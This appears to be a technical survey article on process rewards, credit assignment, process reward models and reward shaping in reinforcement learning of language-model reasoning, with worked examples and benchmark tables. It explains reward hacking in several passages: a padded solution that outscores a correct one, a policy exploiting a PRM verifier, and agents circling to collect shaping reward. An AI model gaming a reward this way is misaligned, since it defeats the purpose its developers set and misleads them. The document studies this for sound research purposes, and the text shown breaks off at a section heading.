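# Process rewards and intermediate credit in reinforcement learning of language-model reasoning

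## Step-by-step reasoning as a reinforcement learning problem

Large language models can solve problems that take many steps of reasoning by writing out the steps before they answer. Since about 2023, developers have trained this ability with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn more reward in future. In the simplest version, the trainer checks only the final answer and gives a reward of one if it is right and zero if it is wrong. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) names DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 as the models that showed how far such training can go. Other methods also give rewards, called process rewards, for the individual steps that lead to the answer.

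### Prefixes, steps and rewards

In one primary-school test problem, a school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, finds 6 pencils broken, and shares the rest equally among 3 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get? A sound solution has three lines: 5 × 12 = 60, 60 − 6 = 54, and 54 ÷ 3 = 18.

Each line is a step, and where one step ends and the next begins is a convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start a new line for every step. The prefix is the prompt plus all steps written so far. Before the second step, it is the question and the line "5 × 12 = 60". The policy is the language model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next step. Suppose that from this prefix the model subtracts the broken pencils three times in four and mistakenly adds them one time in four, writing "60 + 6 = 66".

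In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state and the step is the action. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem this way, but its actions are individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The next state is always the old prefix with the new text appended, so the only randomness is in which step the model writes.

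The outcome reward comes only at the end of the solution, and is 1 if the answer is 18 and 0 otherwise. Rewards are usually not discounted, so a reward received after ten thousand tokens counts as much as an immediate one. The return-to-go at a given step is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the solution. With only an outcome reward, it is 1 at each of the three steps of the sound solution and 0 at each step of a solution that ends in 22.

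Because steps are deterministic, a trainer can return to any point in a solution by feeding the prefix to the model again and letting it continue. Zhang cautions that re-fed text may not restore the exact internal state of the running model, which adds some noise to comparisons between continuations. Zhang also notes that the deterministic description no longer holds when a model browses the web or runs tools, since what happens next then depends partly on the environment.

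### Value and advantage

The value of a prefix is the expected outcome reward when a specified policy completes the solution. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the policy's probability of answering correctly from that prefix. Suppose the model solves the pencil problem in half of its attempts, so the prompt alone has a value of 0.5. The advantage of a step is the change in value it causes. The table gives invented but consistent numbers for a sound solution and a failed one.

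| Solution | Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 5 × 12 = 60 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Sound | 60 − 6 = 54 | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Sound | 54 ÷ 3 = 18 | 0.9 | 1 (the outcome reward) | +0.1 |
| Failed | 5 × 12 = 60 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Failed | 60 + 6 = 66 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Failed | 66 ÷ 3 = 22 | 0.1 | 0 (the outcome reward) | −0.1 |

The advantage of step $a_t$ at prefix $s_t$ is $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward for that step and $V$ is the value. No further reward follows the last step, so the outcome reward takes the place of the next value. When the advantages are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the outcome reward minus the value of the prompt. This sum is 0.5 for the sound solution and −0.5 for the failed one.

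In the last row, the division 66 ÷ 3 = 22 is correct, but the step has a negative advantage because it removes the model's last chance to fix the earlier mistake. A step can therefore be correct even when the solution is unlikely to succeed. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draws the same distinction between a model that grades steps and one that predicts value.

Most steps in real solutions barely change the value, and a few determine the outcome. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after each step on a sample of competition problems and found that most advantages were at or close to zero.

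### How the reward changes the model

The methods in common use descend from one formula, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J$ for its expected reward, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $A$ for the advantage. The trainer samples solutions from the model, then shifts the parameters to make steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

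The true advantages are unknown, so every algorithm has to estimate them. The crudest estimate is the return-to-go, which is right on average but very noisy. To reduce the noise, the trainer subtracts a baseline, a number that depends only on the prefix, such as the model's average reward on the prompt. With a baseline of 0.5, each step of the sound solution has a weight of +0.5 and each step of the failed one has a weight of −0.5. Lambert explains that the expected gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all possible next steps sum to one, so subtracting the same number from each step's weight has no net effect.

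Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a learned baseline. A second network, typically about as large as the language model, is trained on the returns that the model's solutions earn and predicts the value at every token, so different steps of one solution can receive different advantages. PPO also limits each update by no longer pushing a token's probability in the desired direction once it has moved far enough. The value network is PPO's weak point. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well such networks rank alternative next steps, the networks did barely better than chance.

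*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers to the pencil problem are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

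*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step rewards. The trainer normalises the scores of all steps in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. In a three-step solution, the advantage is the sum of all three scores for a token in the first step, but only the final score for a token in the last. An additional step with an above-average score therefore raises the advantage of every earlier token.

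Both algorithms often include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of a fixed reference copy. The penalty restrains the model if it finds an odd way to earn reward. According to Lambert, many projects that train models to reason have switched it off.

### The credit assignment problem

When only the final answer earns a reward, GRPO penalizes "5 × 12 = 60" in the failed solution exactly as much as "60 + 6 = 66". Working out which actions are responsible for a late result is called the credit assignment problem, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces to work by Marvin Minsky in 1961 and Richard Sutton in 1984.

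An outcome reward can identify a good step if the model writes that step often enough. If the line "5 × 12 = 60" has a value of 0.7, then on average seven of every ten solutions that begin with it will succeed. With a baseline of 0.5, the line receives +0.5 seven times and −0.5 three times, for an average of +0.2, which equals its advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how much each prompt counts but not this basic point. The outcome reward is still imprecise, because any single solution carries very little information about any single step.

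Penalizing every step of a failed solution hardly matters when the solution is three lines of arithmetic, but according to Zhang, solutions to hard competition problems run from 10,000 to more than 30,000 tokens. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, looked for the first mistake in failed solutions and found that more than 60% of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step. When the first mistake comes that late, training discourages at least fifty usable steps along with the mistaken one.

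Averaging cannot help when every answer in a group fails. All the rewards are then equal and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out. On a set of olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found this in more than 80% of groups at the start of training.

A training method can assign credit more finely without a new reward. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's value network with direct sampling. The model writes several new continuations from each step of a solution, and the share that succeeds is the value estimate for that step. Their method beat PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems, with the check of the final answer as its only reward. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports a gain over GRPO when the model locates its own first error, returns to that point and tries several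 new endings. Neither method changes the goal of training, but both need extra sampling to assign credit more precisely.

### What a process reward adds, and what can go wrong

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution given the prefix, and is usually trained on human or automatic labels. The step score is the model's raw output, and the step reward is the value the training algorithm receives after any transformation of that score. In the failed solution, a good PRM would give a high score to 5 × 12 = 60 and a low one to 60 + 6 = 66, so a single attempt would provide information that might otherwise take dozens of attempts to get. Step rewards can also separate better solutions from worse ones when every solution in a group fails.

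Lightman and colleagues also argue that feedback on steps can catch wrong reasoning that leads to the right answer, which models trained on outcomes regularly produce. For example, a solution that writes 60 − 6 = 56 and then 56 ÷ 3 = 18 contains two false lines but receives the full outcome reward. In their experiments, however, they used the PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions, not as a reward in training. This is an easier test for the PRM, because the model that writes the solutions never adapts to it.

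Locating the error is also not enough, because penalizing a bad step does not supply a better one. Yang and colleagues tested a small model on 334 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. When the model continued from its own faulty step, 0.07% of continuations succeeded. The rate rose to 1.56% when the model first replaced that step while consulting a reference solution, but only to 0.17% when it replaced the step without one. Changing one step can therefore matter a great deal, but a model that cannot solve a problem also has trouble repairing its own attempt.

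The larger risk is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward in ways that do not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. In a standard example, retold in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a boat in a racing game spins in circles to collect bonus items and never follows the course. Skalse and colleagues call a substitute reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of the two is constant or both rank all policies alike. This is a strict standard, because a reward counts as hackable whenever such a pair of policies exists, whether or not training would lead from the better policy to the worse one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to practice, under which hacking occurs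 when a policy optimised for a plausible substitute ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from.

In the pencil problem, suppose a PRM gives 0.3 to every line that contains no mistake, and the trainer adds these scores to the outcome reward. The sound solution earns 0.9 for its steps and 1 for its answer, for a total of 1.9. Another solution contains the line 5 × 12 = 60 eight times, followed by a wrong answer, and earns 2.4. The repeated lines are padding, steps that earn step reward but do nothing to solve the problem. Maximising the total reward therefore favours the padded solution over the correct one. Every line the PRM scored was correct, so a more accurate grader of correctness would not have helped.

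*CAPO* (2025), which proposes its own method of step-level credit, identifies the field's main difficulty as the tension between a learned model's ability to give fine-grained credit and the policy's ability to exploit that model. The outcome depends on the form of the reward as well as the quality of the scores. Some added rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged, while others, like the 0.3 per line, make a different policy best. For any method that rewards steps, one therefore has to ask whether the step reward helps the model reach the original goal or gives it an additional one.

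## Where step scores come from and what they measure

Whether a step reward helps the model reach its original goal depends first on what the step score measures. It can measure correctness, meaning whether the step is true and follows from the prefix, or the chance of success after the step, which is the value of the new prefix. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model for each. Their process-supervised model estimated the probability that every step so far was correct, and their outcome-supervised model estimated, after each step, the probability that the final answer would be right.

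### A correct step can be useless

Suppose the model opens the pencil problem with "There are 5 boxes, and each holds 12 pencils." The line is true, so a perfect grader of correctness scores it 1. It only repeats the question, so the chance of success stays at 0.5, which is the score a perfect predictor of success gives it. Only the step's advantage, which is the change in the chance of success, is zero, reflecting the lack of progress. If the trainer adds up the scores, ten such lines get 10 points from the grader and 5 from the predictor, but none if the trainer uses the advantage.

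A wrong step can also leave a higher chance of success than a correct one. The step "60 + 6 = 66" is a mistake, but the model still recovers from it one time in ten. On an easier problem, where the model usually corrects its mistakes, a wrong step might leave the chance of success at 0.6, while a flawless first step on an olympiad problem might leave it at 0.01. A low chance of success can therefore come from a hard problem or a weak model as well as from a bad step. It also changes when a different model finishes the solution, whereas the step's correctness stays the same.

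The kind of label a PRM learned from is the best guide to what it measures. *FreePRM* (2025) sorts existing PRMs into classifiers of correctness, models that rank steps by Q-value, and models that estimate value from final answers alone. A Q-value is the expected outcome after taking a given step from a given prefix. Adding that step always produces the same next prefix, so the Q-value equals the next prefix's value. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the name PRM for models that judge the current step and use "value model" for those that predict future success. They argue that the most common automatic method of labeling steps mixes the two.

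### Human labels

Uesato and colleagues collected labels on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false or if the solution could no longer succeed without undoing it. Steps before the mark were labelled "correct" and all steps from the mark onwards "incorrect", so even a true line such as 66 ÷ 3 = 22 would count as incorrect if it came after the mark. The final dataset had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

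These human step labels made little difference to the accuracy of final answers. When Uesato and colleagues used each reward model to choose among 96 solutions per problem, the error rate was 14.1% with the process-supervised model and 14.8% with the outcome-supervised one. One reason may be that the two models had learned similar things. The outcome-supervised model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. The researchers suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than work out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where false steps seldom lead to right answers.

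Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The labellers knew the final answer but did not see a reference solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular method. They mostly labelled solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

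The resulting PRM selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from 1,860 solutions to each. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for an outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had different training data, so the comparison is not exact, but step labels also gave better results in a more controlled, smaller-scale experiment.

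For most of the dataset, labelling stopped at the first bad step. This is still common practice. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines its target as the position of the first error, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on a mistake. A PRM trained on such labels has had no examples of how to score steps that follow an error, so its scores for those steps are extrapolations.

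PRM800K distinguishes useful steps from useless ones. Its labelling instructions defined a step as "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and "positive" if it also made progress towards the solution. The restatement of the pencil problem would be neutral. Lightman and colleagues treated neutral steps as positive when they scored solutions, because this gave 78.2% rather than 77.4%. The choice barely matters when the PRM ranks finished solutions, but if the same score became a reward, a restatement would receive as much as a real advance. A similar problem appeared in the first phase of labelling, when labellers approved steps one at a time and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made almost no progress.

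Some later work grades usefulness more directly. The benchmark PRMBench, as *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it, marks failures of simplicity as well as soundness. But consistent judgements of usefulness are hard to get. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for a system that answers questions by searching documents, compared its automatic labels with those of a frontier model. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up 10% of the sample, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate.

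### Labels from sampled completions

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with sampling. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is a chance of success. To label a step, a language model called the completer writes several endings from that point, and a program checks their final answers. The soft label is the share of endings that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any ending does and 0 otherwise.

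The table applies both rules to the pencil problem with 8 completions. The success counts are invented but typical for each chance of success. The last column gives the probability that the hard label is 1.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Probability of hard label 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restating the question | Yes | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.6% |
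| 5 × 12 = 60 | Yes | 0.7 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 60 − 6 = 54 | Yes | 0.9 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 60 + 6 = 66 | No | 0.1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 57% |

The hard rule is meant to turn a success estimate into a correctness label. A single success would prove that the prefix was sound only if reasoning from a false step never led to the right answer. The completer sometimes repairs a mistake, or reaches the right answer through a second mistake, and the false step then gets a label of 1. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time after a good step, all 8 completions fail about two-thirds of the time, and the good step gets a 0.

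Sampling more completions makes the first error more likely. For the false line in the table, the probability of a hard label of 1 is 34% with 4 completions, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels matched human judgement 86% of the time with 4 completions, and less often with more. Soft labels became more accurate with more sampling, as one would expect of an estimated probability. The researchers still trained their PRM on hard labels, because this needed only two output words, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential".

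Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Labelling every step of a 16-step solution with 8 completions each takes 128 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this number with an algorithm called OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. It samples completions from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, it assumes the first half is correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. A 16-step solution then takes four rounds, or 32 completions. The algorithm also stores its completions in a tree and prioritizes searching wrong solutions that had looked likely to succeed.

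OmegaPRM produced more than 1.5 million labels without human help. When Luo and colleagues used the resulting PRM to weight votes among sampled answers, a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, although some of this gain comes from the voting itself. The binary search relies on the same assumption as the hard rule, so a single lucky recovery from a mistake makes it search the wrong half of the solution.

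### What sampled labels get wrong

The standard test of correctness scores is ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first false step in a solution or report that there is none. Human experts labelled its 3,400 solutions, which 12 language models wrote for problems from primary-school to olympiad level (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, *ScalePRM*, 2025). A model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that approves everything scores zero.

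Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on its ability to pick a correct answer from eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Verdicts of a prompted language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
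| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Sampled labels are good training for picking a right answer, which requires predicting success, although all three PRMs scored slightly below a simple majority vote, which reached 66.2%. The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding false steps, which requires judging correctness, even though it had less than a third of the data. On olympiad problems, it accepted 87% of the flawless solutions, while the PRM trained on sampled labels accepted only 41%. This gap would be expected if low success rates on hard problems had trained the latter PRM to give good steps low scores.

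Part of the difference comes from solutions that reach the right answer through false reasoning. A high score for these solutions can be reasonable as a prediction of success, but not as a grade of correctness. Zhang and colleagues collected such cases from ProcessBench, and every earlier open PRM they tested found the false step in fewer than half of them. Several of these PRMs gave their lowest score in a solution to the final step more than 40% of the time, so they were in effect scoring the answer.

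Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter versions of the hard rule, requiring two, three or more successes out of 8, rather than one, for a step to count as correct. Each increase made the PRM worse on both tests. They got a larger gain by combining two kinds of label, keeping a solution only if the sampled completions and a prompted language model placed the first error at the same step. This filter kept only about 40% of the data, but a PRM trained on that data far outperformed one trained on all the sampled labels. *Athena* (2025) similarly keeps only labels on which a weak and a strong completer agree. This can remove some wrong steps that only the strong completer recovers from and some correct steps that only the weak completer fails to finish.

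How to combine the step scores of a solution also depends on what they measure. Taking the product or the minimum makes sense for correctness scores, because one false step spoils a proof. It doesn't make sense for chances of success, because the last score already takes the whole solution into account. The sound pencil solution, for example, has success scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 1, whose product is 0.63, although the solution is certainly right. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on sampled completions, while the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on direct judgements of steps.

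A PRM that grades steps well may still be poor at predicting whether a solution will succeed. Cinquin and Pleiss (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used a PRM from the same Qwen family to guide a search through partial solutions. The PRM's scores tracked the true values of prefixes poorly and became less reliable deeper into a solution. The study covered only 23 problems, but its result is a reason not to assume that any PRM's scores are value estimates.

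Sampled labels remain in use in late 2026. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses them to train a model that writes software tests. It labels each step mainly by comparing the step's success rate with that of the preceding prefix, so the label is closer to a measure of progress. When humans checked 450 of the labels, they changed 46, or about 10%.

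### Written verdicts

A third source of scores is a language model that reads the solution and writes out its judgement. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls such PRMs generative, in contrast to discriminative PRMs, which output only a number. The written judgement is about whether the step itself is correct. It requires no completions or known final answer, but its quality is limited by the model that writes it.

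Rahman and colleagues improved such verdicts by taking a majority vote. They had one model write 8 solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems and a larger model verify every solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label. They then picked one written verification that matched the majority on every step and used it as a training example for a 14-billion-parameter PRM.

This PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for a PRM trained on single verifications and 66.4 for one whose training verifier had access to the correct final answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a verifier given the answer tends to judge steps by the outcome, approving false steps in solutions that end well and rejecting sound steps in solutions that end badly. The 1.1-point gap between this PRM and the one trained with the answer is small, however, so the safer conclusion is that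 voting can replace the reference answer without lowering the score.

The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single verification on 76%. If the 16 verifications made independent errors at the same rate on every step, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall means that the verifier tends to repeat its mistakes on the same steps, which more votes cannot correct. A policy in training could learn to produce steps that the verifier tends to misjudge, and when Rahman and colleagues used their PRMs as rewards, the policy found ways to exploit them.

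The next table compares these results with others on ProcessBench. The ScalePRM score comes from Rahman and colleagues and the rest from Zhang and colleagues.

| Model | Source of the step scores | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | Prompted to write verdicts | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled completions, filtered by written verdicts | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampled completions, filtered by written verdicts | 73.5 |
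| ScalePRM (14B) | Majority of 16 written verdicts | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted to write verdicts | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Sampled completions | 31.5 |

The models differ in size and starting point, so the table does not isolate the effect of the labels. The highest score, 87.9, came from a general reasoning model from 2024 that was not specially trained as a PRM. Frontier models have improved greatly since then, so this score is best read as a lower bound on what a prompted model can do in late 2026. ProcessBench also does not measure whether a PRM recognizes useful steps, so a PRM could score 100 and still give full marks to steps that only restate the question.

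### Implicit process rewards

It is also possible to get step scores without labelling any steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. The reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_\phi$, learns from finished solutions and their outcomes. The score of a whole solution $y$ is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two copies assign to it:

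$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong ones, so the trained copy comes to favour text typical of successful solutions.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum over steps. The running total after step $t$ is

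$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th step and $y_{\le t}$ is everything up to step $t$. Yuan and colleagues prove that this total is an estimate of how the solution will turn out. To see why, let the reference model finish the solution in every possible way, and average $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$, which is just the ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, over the endings $z$:

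$$\sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\, \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})\,\pi_\phi(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

The reference model's probabilities for the endings cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for them sum to one. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

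$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the reference model might continue, with extra weight on good endings. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the ordinary mean, which a soft label estimates, and as $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the score of the best possible ending, which a hard label estimates.

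The step reward is the difference between two successive totals:

$$r_t = q_t - q_{t-1} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the reference copy writes 60 − 6 = 54 with probability 0.75 and 60 + 6 = 66 with probability 0.25, and training shifts these to 0.9 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the correct step gets a reward of log(0.9/0.75) = +0.18 and the incorrect one gets log(0.1/0.25) = −0.92. If restating the question does not affect the outcome, training should leave its probability about the same, so its reward is about zero. The step rewards add up to the score of the whole solution, however many steps there are.

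The derivation guarantees only that $q_t$ is an exact average of the trained model's own score, so if the model scores finished solutions wrongly, it scores steps wrongly too. The average is over continuations from the fixed reference model, but the policy in training may come to behave quite differently. Because $q_0$ is zero for every prompt, easy or hard, $q_t$ measures how much the prospects of success have changed since the start, not the probability of success.

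Yuan and colleagues trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. The best version of their method averaged 50.4% accuracy when selecting among solutions by three models, against 47.8% for their reproduction of Math-Shepherd. Math-Shepherd needed about 38.8 times as much computation as the version of their method that used the least, mostly because of the sampling. Further training on step labels brought no improvement, although the labels came from sampled completions and were noisy.

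Implicit scores do much worse as judgements of correctness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ProcessBench, two implicit PRMs scored about 31 and wrongly flagged more than half of the flawless solutions, even on primary-school problems. The test is not quite fair, because an implicit reward is a change in expected outcome, and a correct step can leave that outcome unchanged or lower it. Implicit rewards may also be unreliable predictors of outcomes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis according to which implicit rewards for single tokens fit the training data well but often generalise poorly.

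Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned the idea into a training method called PRIME. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the procedure. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a checker grades the final answers. The trainer keeps only prompts with both right and wrong answers and updates the implicit PRM on the outcomes of that same batch. Each token's advantage combines the implicit rewards from that token onward with the outcome reward, after subtracting a baseline computed from the other answers in the group. Because the PRM needs only outcomes, the trainer can keep updating it on the policy's latest solutions, which would be very expensive with human step labels. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only where outcomes are either right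 or wrong, and instead trains an implicit PRM on pairs of better and worse attempts.

Cui and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on example solutions. PRIME then raised its average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1%. The final model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with 10% of the training data. According to its Hugging Face model card, it used 230,000 example solutions where Qwen's used 2.5 million, and needed no separately trained reward model. However, the 15.1% is a gain over the model before any reinforcement learning, so it includes any improvement the outcome reward would have produced alone. Rahman and colleagues list PRIME at an average of 43.6% on six benchmarks. They obtained 43.9% from the same base model with outcome rewards only, though with different training data.

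## When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding step scores to the outcome reward can make the wrong policy best, even when the scores are accurate. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

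Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the trainer adds 3 for every forward move, a step forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent does best by moving back and forth forever. If the trainer also subtracts 3 for every backward move, the same round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, as it did without any added reward, and the agent does best by heading for the goal.

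### The shaping theorem

Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the repair of the bicycle problem into a general rule. The trainer chooses a potential, which is any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and for every move from state $s$ to state $s'$ adds the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

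where $\gamma$ is the discount factor of the original problem. The theorem states that every policy that is best under the new reward is also best under the old one, and vice versa. The potential can be a poor guide to the task, and the result still holds. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975.

The proof follows a single attempt through its states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. If $U$ is the original return and $r_t$ the original reward at step $t$, the shaped return is

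$$U_\Phi = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\left[r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In the sum of the added rewards, every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and the two cancel. If the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the agent's actions. The added reward therefore changes the total by the same amount for every attempt from the same start, and the shaped reward ranks all policies as the original reward did.

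Starting the same sum at an intermediate state $s_t$ shows that shaping lowers the return-to-go by $\Phi(s_t)$. This reduction is the same for every action available at $s_t$, so the order of the actions doesn't change. *Reward Shaping* proves this for every policy, not just the best one, and concludes that a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. This matters for a language model because it may be unable to represent the best policy. Exact shaping also meets Skalse and colleagues' strict standard for a reward that cannot be hacked. These results still hold with a KL penalty, because the penalty depends on the policy and not on the potential.

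### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless one assumes more about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy best. (They set aside multiplying all rewards by a positive number, which leaves the best policy unchanged.) Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state that for every added reward that does not come from a potential, there is some task in which an agent can exploit it. The original proof lets the rules for how actions lead to new states vary freely, but *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the converse still holds over a much smaller set of such rules.

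The converse still allows other added rewards to leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. For example, an extra point for a correct final answer to the pencil problem doesn't come from a potential that ends at zero, but the best policy is still to answer 18. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies. In step-by-step reasoning, the rule for reaching new states is also known in advance, since each step extends the prefix. A reward that might change the best policy under some other rule therefore may not do so in reasoning, and its form has to be examined for this case.

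### Why the end of the solution decides

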